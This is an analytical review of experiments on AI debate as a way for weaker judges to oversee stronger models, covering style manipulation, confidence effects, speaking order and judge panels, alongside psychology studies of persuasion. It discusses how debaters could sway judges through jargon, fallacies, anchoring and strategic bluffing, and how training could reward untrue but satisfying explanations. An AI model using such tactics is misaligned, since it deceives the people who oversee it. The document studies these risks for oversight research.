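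We can learn little from the experiment about emotional or aggressive debaters, because there were few of them. The researchers told the consultant that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty", and that persuasive rhetoric and emotional resonance would count in its favour. But when two language models classified the arguments, the most common strategy by far was presenting conflicting evidence, which both detected in 67% of debates. Consultants and debaters rarely tried to build rapport, appeal to empathy or tell stories. The strategies Rahman and colleagues report do not include certainty or contempt.

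They also used language models as judges, both on the Covid claims and on a set of climate claims that only the models judged. On both subjects, the models' accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, while debate gave steadier results. GPT-4o's verdicts still depended partly on whether the side with the right answer spoke first. For the Covid claims, some model judges role-played real participants, using their backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about the background and 77.3% when they did not, so the chance to tailor arguments to the judge did not visibly reduce accuracy.

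Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker opinions, so they wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and given up because they were not viable. The debater with the true statement pointed to Concorde, which had carried passengers from 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The reply is neat and confident, and a judge who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which debater to believe.

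The five experiments with people yielded 507 usable judgements. In the basic debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way. In consultancy, where one persuasive speaker argued without an opponent, 16 of 80 people moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it, leaving accuracy at 48.8%. Yet their average confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points in debate.

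The improvement is real but modest in absolute terms. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, because the false statements fitted common misconceptions, and 53 right answers out of 92 could still have come from guessing. People who began with the wrong general belief about a technology improved most, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by less than the margin of error for groups of this size. The direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence for debate.

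Model judges without an assigned belief gave mixed results on the same debates.

| Model judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Gemma answered most of the questions correctly without a debate, but lost that advantage entirely after reading both sides. The larger models probably had less to gain than people did, since their training data likely included the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This would explain why model judges gained so much from debates about stories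 hidden from them. It also fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When Carro and colleagues told judge models to hold a general belief, debate reinforced that belief in some of them. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Debate did more to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. Both models had read the same arguments, so the difference came from how they judged them.

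### Whether panels correct individual judges

If people respond to different arguments, a panel might cancel out some of their errors. Carro and colleagues tested this after the fact by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

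Both increases measure the debate's effect on groups, since the groups voted before and after it. Pooling votes helped less. Individuals in two of the three experiments that supplied the groups were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so pooling their votes added perhaps one to four percentage points.

Weighting judges' votes by confidence works only if confident judges are right more often. They were after these debates, and those who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. But consultancy had raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, and a forceful debater might do the same. Weighting would then give more influence to the people the debater had misled. Carro and colleagues did not vary how forcefully the debaters spoke, so their result doesn't show whether weighted voting reduces the influence of style or increases it.

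Discussion did not help people much either. In groups of two to four, accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues put several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a judging panel, told some to hold a true general belief and others a false one, and let them discuss the debate. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they did so more readily when their own belief was true.

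| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the varied panels, which mixed models and gave them different personal backgrounds, judges who were wrong gave in more often than judges who were right. The evidence is stronger for panels of seven judges than for panels of three. One test, which controlled for differences in confidence, found no statistically significant gap between right and wrong judges on uniform three-judge panels (p = 0.22).

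The judges who were right in that test had reported slightly more confidence than those who were wrong, but they gave in more often. The majority's influence evidently mattered more than confidence in these discussions, and requiring agreement strengthened it. When three-judge panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, and also that the models may have stuck more firmly to the false beliefs they had been told to hold.

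### What average accuracy says about style

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, which counts against the fear that persuasion mainly helps liars. If selection for approval had favoured bluster over evidence, the advantage of arguing for the truth would have shrunk as debaters improved, but it grew. Any advantage that style gave to wrong answers did not outpace the benefit of being right, at least for debaters who could support their case with quotes that a program checked against a text, and who chose among a limited number of drafts. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that this is much less certain when there is no such text.

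In these tests of accuracy, both debaters were usually copies of one model with nearly the same instructions, so they probably sounded much alike. A gain in average accuracy therefore does not show how strongly judges respond to style. A judge who strongly prefers forceful speakers could score 88% in such debates and still rule against a correct but hesitant debater who faced a forceful opponent.

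An average can also hide judges who move in opposite directions, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with true and false beliefs. If forceful debaters helped inattentive people but misled unsure ones, the overall score might stay the same. A developer who saw only that score would not know which judges to exclude from which debates.

How much harm a given bias can do depends on how accurate the judges are. With b = 0.35, the style shift would be about 3.7 points for judges as accurate as the people in Khan and colleagues' debates, and about 8.5 points for those as accurate as the judges in Carro and colleagues' basic experiment.

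## Whether presentation alone moves human judges of AI debates

In a 2026 experiment with 369 people, Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested whether manner alone moves judges. They had language models write debates about who committed a crime and restyled one side's speeches. The restyling raised that side's win rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

### How the debates were built

The debates concerned four short mysteries from a puzzle website, each with a published solution. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect the site's readers had found most suspicious.

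In "The Diamond Necklace", a wealthy hostess leaves a necklace on her bed during a dinner party and finds it gone. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent the thick carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, a clumsy guest in a baggy suit with large pockets. On the website, 1,040 readers voted Fiona guilty and 913 voted the colonel guilty, so the wrong answer was tempting.

Each debater spoke three times. In the first two turns, both described the case to a judge who had not read the story, choosing facts that suited their side but accusing nobody. They made their accusations in turns three and four, and attacked each other's accusations in turns five and six. Neither could invent facts. Each debate was roughly 600 to 830 words long.

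Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways. In the anchoring version, the debater presented one clue as the central issue and kept returning to it, so that the judge would weigh everything else against it. The jargon version put ordinary facts into legal or technical language, so a witness's slip about timing might become "a localized temporal inconsistency". In the fallacy version, the debater relied on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as a straw man (attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim) or a false dilemma (pretending only two explanations exist). The wordy version added a second reason with its own facts.

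Each story had 17 debates, one neutral and 16 manipulated, for 68 in all. For each story, the side accusing the culprit received each of the four manipulations in two debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect received it in two others. Because both sides received every manipulation equally often, a difficult story could not create a shift by itself.

The judges, recruited online, earned $4.50, plus a 50-cent bonus if they picked the side accusing the real culprit. They had to open the turns in order and wait before moving on. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could compare a restyled speech with the plain version.

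### How far the verdicts moved

The manipulated side won 174 of 297 debates (58.6%). It would have won about half if the manipulations had no effect. The style-shift formula gives the same 8.6-point difference, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

This did not show up in the judges' accuracy, which was between 51% and 52% in both the neutral and the manipulated debates, hardly better than guessing. The judges had never seen the story and had no verified quotations, so the result applies best to judges with little information.

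The separate estimates for the four manipulations are much less certain.

| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but every interval includes zero, so none is statistically significant alone. Only the pooled estimate is reliable. These figures don't show that length sways people more than jargon does.

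The pooled figure also smooths over a lopsided pattern.

| Who was manipulated | Judges | First speaker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 50% |

Restyling the second speaker's case seems to have helped that speaker a great deal, while restyling the first speaker's case had no visible effect. The statistical model assumes that a manipulation has the same effect for either speaker. With only 72 neutral verdicts, chance would produce a departure this large from that assumption about one time in twenty, so the pattern is only weak evidence. If the pattern is real, presentation mainly helps the side that would otherwise lose.

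Liu and colleagues dropped 31 of the 400 people who finished, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words per minute, a limit that was not in their preregistered plan. The exclusions probably made little difference. About 23 of the 31 had judged manipulated debates, and if their votes had been included and split evenly, the manipulated side would still have won about 58% of the time.

### Whether style caused the shift

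Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six language models before showing it to people. They regenerated the debate unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6-point figure therefore comes from speeches that had already swayed at least one model, and a jargon-filled speech that hadn't been screened this way might have less effect.

Rewriting a speech until it persuades a model may also improve it by accident, for instance by making a clue easier to follow, and the neutral speeches never got these extra attempts. Putting plain rewrites through the same screening would have shown how much of the shift came from repeated attempts. But training gives a debater far more attempts, so 8.6 points may understate how much a trained debater could sway judges.

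Some of the manipulations changed more than wording. The wordy speeches included an extra reason, which the researchers' list of evidence identifies as the colonel's pockets. This may have swayed one judge, who chose the side accusing the colonel "because it highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". Anchoring added no new facts, but it changed the structure of the speech by adding sentences that pointed back to the chosen clue. The fallacies kept the facts but changed the reasoning, so on a strict definition they are not style either. Only jargon changed wording alone, and its estimate is weak evidence by itself.

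The opponent's speeches stayed fixed, so the opponent could not point out a straw man or translate the jargon into plain English. Even in the neutral debates, each rebuttal answered a planned summary of the other side's claim, not its actual words. Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that presentation can influence judgments "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", because the opponent never had an opportunity to respond to the manipulation. The optimistic case for debate depends on such replies, so this experiment does not test it.

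The researchers also told the debaters to use these styles, so the experiment can show that people are susceptible to them, but not that a debater would adopt them unprompted.

### Whether speaking first helps

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the neutral debates, at 75% versus 32%. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that people favour the first speaker, and say that balancing the order across stories removed any confounding.

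The speaking order never changed within any of the four stories. The debater accusing the culprit always went first in "The Diamond Necklace" and in a story about a missing quarterback, and always second in stories about a stolen briefcase and a stolen trophy. Comparing the two orders therefore means comparing two pairs of stories. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. If the briefcase debate was hard for some other reason, its low accuracy would look just like an effect of order.

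There are some signs that speaking order mattered. People found the second pair of stories harder, but neither of two comparisons suggests that it was simply more difficult. The website's readers, who had the full stories, found one fairly obvious culprit and one less obvious culprit in each pair. The six language models that judged the neutral debates did better on the second pair, with 8 of 12 verdicts correct, than on the first, with 5 of 12. But the models' verdicts may have been skewed towards the second speaker, since they went to the first speaker in only 9 of 24 neutral debates, compared with 51 of 72 for people.

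Measuring the effect of speaking order would require debates on the same story in both orders, which Carro and colleagues generated for their own experiments. Until someone does this with these stories, the gap of more than 20 points is a good reason to balance speaking order in every debate, but it doesn't reliably show how much order matters. The 8.6-point shift doesn't have this problem, because the manipulations changed sides within each story.

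### Whether judges notice manipulation

After the verdict, the researchers asked judges whether they had noticed biased debating, meaning features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who had read a neutral debate, which contained no biased debating.

Only 88 of the 297 judges of manipulated debates (30%) correctly named the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) also identified the type of manipulation. Extra length was the easiest type to recognise. Among judges of debates with extra length, 21% named both the side and the type, compared with about 8% for each of the other types.

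The 88 judges who correctly identified the biased debater had voted for that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a manipulation may discount the argument. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out the reverse explanation, because judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just ruled against a debater has a reason to call that debater the biased one.

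Noticing the manipulation did not make judges more accurate either. Those who identified the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the rest 51%. A judge who marks down the manipulated side will reject true accusations as well as false ones. To be more accurate, the judge has to ignore the manner and assess the rest of the argument.

People who said they were familiar with the manipulation they had read followed it as often as people who were not, and experience judging debates did not reliably help people resist it.

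Of the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but most of this difference comes from the necklace story. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the rest, at 63% compared with 76%. In manipulated debates, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater 31 times out of 45. Checklists that direct judges to the evidence may still be worth testing, but these figures do not show that they would work.

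### Whether confident judges are more reliable

In the detective debates, the 107 judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half of the time. A developer who trained only on these confident verdicts would therefore have kept mostly wrong ones. Each extra point of confidence also went with 19% higher odds of having chosen the manipulated side, although this result only just reached statistical significance (p = .048).

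Judges' confidence was a better guide in Carro and colleagues' debates, but a developer who kept only the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence would have discarded 72% of all verdicts.

In Rahman and colleagues' study of Covid-19 claims, judges were overconfident after debates, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence, but less so than after hearing a single consultant. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335).

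The most likely explanation for these differences is how much the judges learned. People became more accurate after the science and Covid debates, so their confidence could partly reflect what they had learned. Judges of the detective debates were close to guessing, and their confidence rarely came from knowing the right answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that more time and outside research do not necessarily correct false confidence. They asked 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave their own view first, read the model's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written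 to help them check its answer.

The research made participants more confident in the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though their confidence rose less when it was wrong. They ended up right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer from the model, which was right 75% of the time. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as proof that the model was right. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions attached to wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

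Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known success. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. People can achieve this without catching a single error, so it is not necessarily a sign of good supervision. For example, someone who knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answer to the rest, where it is right 60% of the time, will score 72%.

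The transcripts fit this explanation for one of the two sets of questions, which tested factual knowledge. People sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, an average of 4.5 against 5.6 for wrong answers, and they did best when they sent none. This is not proof, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But if people were deferring to the model, the method would do little to protect them from a more capable model whose errors they could not recognise.

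Debate did not clearly solve the problem in a smaller experiment by the same team. People who chatted with GPT-3.5 answered 69% of questions correctly, and those who also read one argument for each answer reached 73%. The model alone scored 75%. These debates had a single turn and no rebuttals, so the results are weak evidence about longer debates.

This work concerns what people believe about the speaker, which can sway them before they read the argument. None of it varied style. Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge should ideally not know which side the model under supervision favours. This is easy to arrange when an experimenter assigns the answers, but harder when one debater defends the model's own work and the other attacks it.

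### Rudeness and certainty

The detective debates did not test the aspects of tone and conduct most closely tied to rhetorical dominance. Liu and colleagues told the debaters not to change how certain they claimed to be. They also had a language model score every debate for quality, with respectful and non-abusive conduct as one of six criteria. Both sides needed at least 27 points out of 30, so an insulting speech was unlikely to pass. Both sides also earned points for a confident tone, so any advantage from certainty was meant to be available to both.

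A search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment in which human judges read AI debates that differed in rudeness, aggression or stated confidence. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) varies toxic behaviour in debates, but only among language models. The closest evidence on how certainty and hostility affect human judges comes from outside AI debate.

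## Whether sounding certain persuades people

Listeners usually find a confident speaker more persuasive than a hesitant one, but confidence can count against a speaker who turns out to be wrong. Psychologists have shown this with financial advisers, witnesses and people who guess strangers' weights from photographs. Both effects matter for AI debate, because a debater can sound certain about anything, but its opponent may catch its mistakes.

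### Why listeners trust confidence

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the rule of thumb by which listeners take certainty as a sign of knowledge. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better than the pasta place, and Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds sure, Ben does well to follow her even if she never says why. They both want a good meal, so Ava has nothing to gain by bluffing.

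The rule works as long as speakers are calibrated. Suppose one friend is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and another, who has separate information, is 60% sure that it is no. If both are calibrated and the listener started with no opinion, the odds in favour of yes are 9/1 × 4/6, or 6 to 1, so the listener can be 86% sure of yes without hearing either friend's reasons. But if both friends say "90%" whatever they know, their claims cancel out and the listener stays at 50%. If only one exaggerates, the listener will tend to follow that one.

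Pulford and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of students in which one partner had much better evidence than the other. In the first experiment, both looked at the same nine photographs of suspects, and each had a police-style composite picture. One partner's composite closely resembled the culprit, while the other's resembled nobody in particular. They could talk but couldn't show each other their composites. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed. The other two experiments used a simpler task, matching geometric shapes by size.

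| Task | People | Partner with strong evidence prevailed | Partner with weak evidence prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, in person | 56 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes, in person | 82 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, in person or by text chat | 78 | 85% | 10% |

Partners with strong evidence also reported more confidence (84 versus 68 on a 100-point scale in the second experiment). Text chat worked as well as conversation across a table, so speakers can convey certainty without a firm voice or a steady gaze. This matters for AI debates, which judges usually read. In the third experiment, the better-informed partner proposed an answer first in 73% of trials, and this may have been the main signal. But people who answered first more often also prevailed more often when their evidence was weak.

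More dominant people were also more persuasive when they had weak evidence. This result is tentative because Pulford and colleagues examined many personality traits in 78 students and had found no effect of assertiveness in their first two experiments.

The researchers varied the evidence rather than confidence itself, so the better-informed partner may have persuaded partly by describing a closer match. That is plausible for the faces, which students discussed in detail, down to the earrings. It explains less of the result for the shapes, where the whole conversation could be one partner asking "A?" and the other agreeing.

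Pulford and colleagues expect the rule to hold only where people share an interest in the right answer. Their counterexample is a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years. A debater is more like the dealer, because its reward depends on winning. A judge should therefore give no weight to a debater's certainty unless the rules penalize overstatement. But a judge who can't assess the argument may have little else to rely on.

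### Why a weak judge relies on surface cues

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes when people rely on such cues and when they think an argument through, or "elaborate". Collins et al. (2018) summarise the model as two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people analyse the arguments, and on the peripheral route, they rely on simple cues, such as who is speaking. People can use both at once, but one usually dominates, and which one depends on how able and motivated they are to follow the argument.

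*The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* (Cain and Smith, 2025) applies the model to jurors. Jurors lean on peripheral cues when they cannot understand the testimony, when it is full of jargon, or when they have no strong opinion or personal stake in the matter. They are more likely to follow the content if the expert argues clearly in plain language.

A judge in an AI debate fits this description well, being weaker than the debaters by design and having no personal stake in the answer. Paying judges for right answers may increase their motivation, but it doesn't make them able to check a proof or a passage they have never read. If the model is right, a debater's manner will matter most on the questions judges are least able to check, which are also the questions for which developers most need debate.

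Besides relying on surface cues, judges who can't follow a debate may fall back on opinions they already held, as some of Carro and colleagues' model judges did. Cain and Smith gave 425 people the case of a man with schizophrenia who had killed someone and pleaded insanity. Everyone read the same expert testimony, but the expert's credentials were impressive in one version and modest in the other. Participants' existing attitudes to the insanity defence predicted whether they accepted the plea, and the expert's credentials did not seem to matter.

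Reflective people also take confidence into account. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that they regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. This suggests that reflective people consider how sure anyone could reasonably be, and rate an adviser who claims more certainty than that as less expert. A debater would therefore be more likely to persuade such judges if it expressed some doubt, whether or not it had any.

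### When nobody checks the speaker

Price and Stone ran an early test of the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the last two they also took the adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

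The effect of sounding certain can be small. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated an experiment in which experts' restaurant recommendations had been more persuasive when they expressed doubt. With 1,018 participants, they did not find that pattern. Confident recommendations were more persuasive overall, by 0.18 standard deviations, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero. With an effect of that size, a random reader of the confident recommendation would be more persuaded than a random reader of the hesitant one about 55% of the time.

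Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found a much larger effect when listeners had no way to check. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Accurate estimates earned tickets in a lottery for a $100 prize. After a first estimate, each person received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. For example, the adviser might be 95% confident that the stranger weighed between 160 and 169 pounds. Participants could then revise their estimate.

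Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and hesitant ones about 30% sure. Half of each kind were right every time and half were wrong every time, so confidence revealed nothing about accuracy. Sah and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance that people moved towards the advice:

influence = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 190 from an adviser and settles on 180 has moved 30 of the 40 pounds toward the advice, an influence of 75%. The researchers also varied whether people could find out how accurate their adviser had been.

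| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 60% |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |
| Free | 72% | 63% |

Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's answer, whether or not the adviser was right. With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones, and the difference in how much they followed confident and hesitant advisers was small enough to be due to chance.

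The most troubling results for debate came when people had to give up a ticket to get feedback. That was a lot to give up, since nobody could win more than two per photograph, and people bought feedback only about 22% of the times they could. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confident advisers persuaded people and also made them less inclined to check whether the advice was any good.

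Confident advisers had about twice the influence of hesitant ones (83% versus 42%) among people who never bought feedback, but confidence made no difference among those who did. Because people chose whether to buy feedback, those who bought it may have been more careful to begin with. Still, a judge of an AI debate faces a similar choice whenever checking a claim means rereading a long transcript or looking up a quotation. If a confident tone discourages checking, the judge could accept a false claim despite having the means to refute it.

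### When an error comes out

A debater's opponent can do some of the checking for the judge. The closest parallel comes from experiments on witnesses who make mistakes, by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The witness was either certain or unsure, and either made no visible mistake or gave a time that was off by an hour and a half.

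Students believed the certain witness more than the unsure one when there was no mistake, but less when there was one. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted being unsure was as likely to secure a guilty verdict as a certain witness who made no mistake.

The second experiment was more like a debate. Two witnesses, one confident and one not, gave 103 participants conflicting accounts of a car accident. The participants at first believed the confident witness, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they believed the unconfident one.

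This offers hope that an opponent can keep bluster in check, since exposing one error was enough to make confidence hurt a witness's credibility instead of helping it. But exposing the error did not help participants work out the truth about the accident. Both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake on a side issue, and the one who had hedged benefited. An honest debater who firmly states a correct answer but gets a date wrong could lose to a liar who hedges. Opponents would then have reason to look for even minor slips by a confident speaker.

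In a later pair of experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that credibility depended on whether a witness had good reason to believe what they said, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. So a debater who can give a good reason for a confident mistake may keep the judge's trust.

People do not always notice poor calibration, apparently because reacting to a speaker's confidence is easier than keeping track of whether it is justified. Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser, and Sah and colleagues suspected this was because the students found it harder to compare confidence with accuracy than readers of Tenney's transcripts did. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children of five and six used both a speaker's confidence and accuracy to decide whom to trust, but only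 adults marked down speakers whose confidence did not match their accuracy.

Sah and colleagues also found that advisers can lose credibility without losing influence. In an earlier experiment, 184 people received free feedback after each of the first five photographs, then saw five more without feedback. At the end, they rated their adviser on a five-point scale.

| Adviser | Credibility when right | Credibility when wrong |
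|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Hesitant | 3.67 | 2.84 |

The ratings showed the same reversal as with Tenney's witnesses, with participants thinking worse of a confident adviser who kept making mistakes than of a hesitant one who made the same mistakes. But how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence had no clear effect in either direction. A debate verdict is more like a change of estimate than a rating of character, so exposing a debater's mistakes may remove the advantage of sounding certain without making it a disadvantage.

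In all these experiments, the information about errors came from a neutral source. In Sah and colleagues' study, the experimenter told participants that their adviser was three intervals off, and nobody disputed it. A judge in a debate hears about an error from an opponent who wants to win, and the accused debater will probably deny the error as confidently as they made it. The judge then has two confident speakers and no feedback, and people relied on confidence most when they had no feedback. Exposing an error should work best when the judge can confirm it directly, for instance when a program has checked a quotation against the text.

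If judges punish exposed bluffs, training could teach debaters where to bluff rather than to be honest. A debater would gain by hedging on points its opponent can easily disprove and sounding certain about the rest. Its overall confidence might then look reasonable while misleading the judge on the points that decide the question.

### How witnesses speak in court

Researchers began to study confident speech in real trials in the 1970s. *Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) drew on more than 150 hours of tape recordings of all the criminal trials in one North Carolina court over the summer of 1974. Members of the same group distinguished "powerless" speech, which is full of hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("um"), questioning intonation and intensifiers such as "very", from "powerful" speech, which has few of them. Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978) compared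 responses to testimony in the two styles. In this line of research, mock jurors rated both male and female witnesses as more convincing, competent and trustworthy when they used powerful speech.

Intensifiers are part of the powerless style, so emphasizing a claim is not the same as sounding certain of it. A debater who writes that the evidence "very clearly and truly" proves a point may sound less sure than one who just states it. Most of the style's original features, such as saying "um", disappear in a language model's writing unless someone asks for them, which leaves hedges.

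*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) tested these two features separately from the rest of the style. In simulated testimony, speakers who rarely hedged or hesitated were rated the most authoritative and attractive, and both features affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* later showed that the effect of a hedge on a speaker's apparent authority depends on how expert the speaker is. Researchers have learned more about how listeners rate such speakers than about how often the speakers change anyone's mind, which is what a debater needs to do.

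Sounding too certain may also make an expert witness less credible. In one experiment, 317 psychology students each watched one of three filmed versions of an expert testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. They found the moderately confident expert the most credible. In that version, the expert spoke at a steady pace and said "I am reasonably certain", whereas the highly confident expert said "I am certain" and used words like "always".

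But the highly confident expert also spoke loudly and fast and leaned forward, and the least confident one had a quivering voice and lost their train of thought. The pushy manner, rather than the certainty, may have put the students off. A written debate would remove the voice and posture, so it is unclear whether sounding "reasonably certain" would still work better in writing.

Witnesses can also become more certain without learning anything. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a witness might hesitantly pick out a suspect, and a police officer might then tell the witness that the choice was clearly right. By the trial, the witness is sincerely confident, and jurors who never saw the original hesitation have convicted innocent people on such testimony. A debater that writes many drafts and submits the one most likely to win could mislead a judge in a similar way, because the judge would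 see the confident draft but not the cautious ones.

More recent research suggests that jurors care more about the explanation than who gives it. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, asked 1,853 mock jurors in three studies to read an expert's testimony about touch DNA, the traces people leave on objects they handle. They varied the expert's degree, gender and hands-on contact with the evidence. None of these consistently influenced verdicts. Only jurors' satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted how expert they thought the witness was. Jurors who thought the witness more expert were more likely to convict, the verdict the testimony supported.

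A satisfying explanation can owe much to how confident the testimony sounds, so these studies do not show that substance beat style. Gittings and colleagues measured satisfaction because jurors know whether an explanation satisfies them even when they cannot tell whether it is correct. In the third study, they also tried to make the explanation more or less satisfying by changing how confident, clear and fluent the testimony was. Jurors who already leaned towards conviction may also have been more easily satisfied. A debater trained on such verdicts would learn to give satisfying explanations, whether or not they were true.

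### Whether volume persuades more than certainty

Recent experiments suggest that AI's persuasiveness has a different source. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told which they were chatting with. The AI changed people's minds more than the human persuaders did, even though the humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

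Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the human debaters and constraining the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In a separate condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly a human debater's message length and writing speed.

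| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

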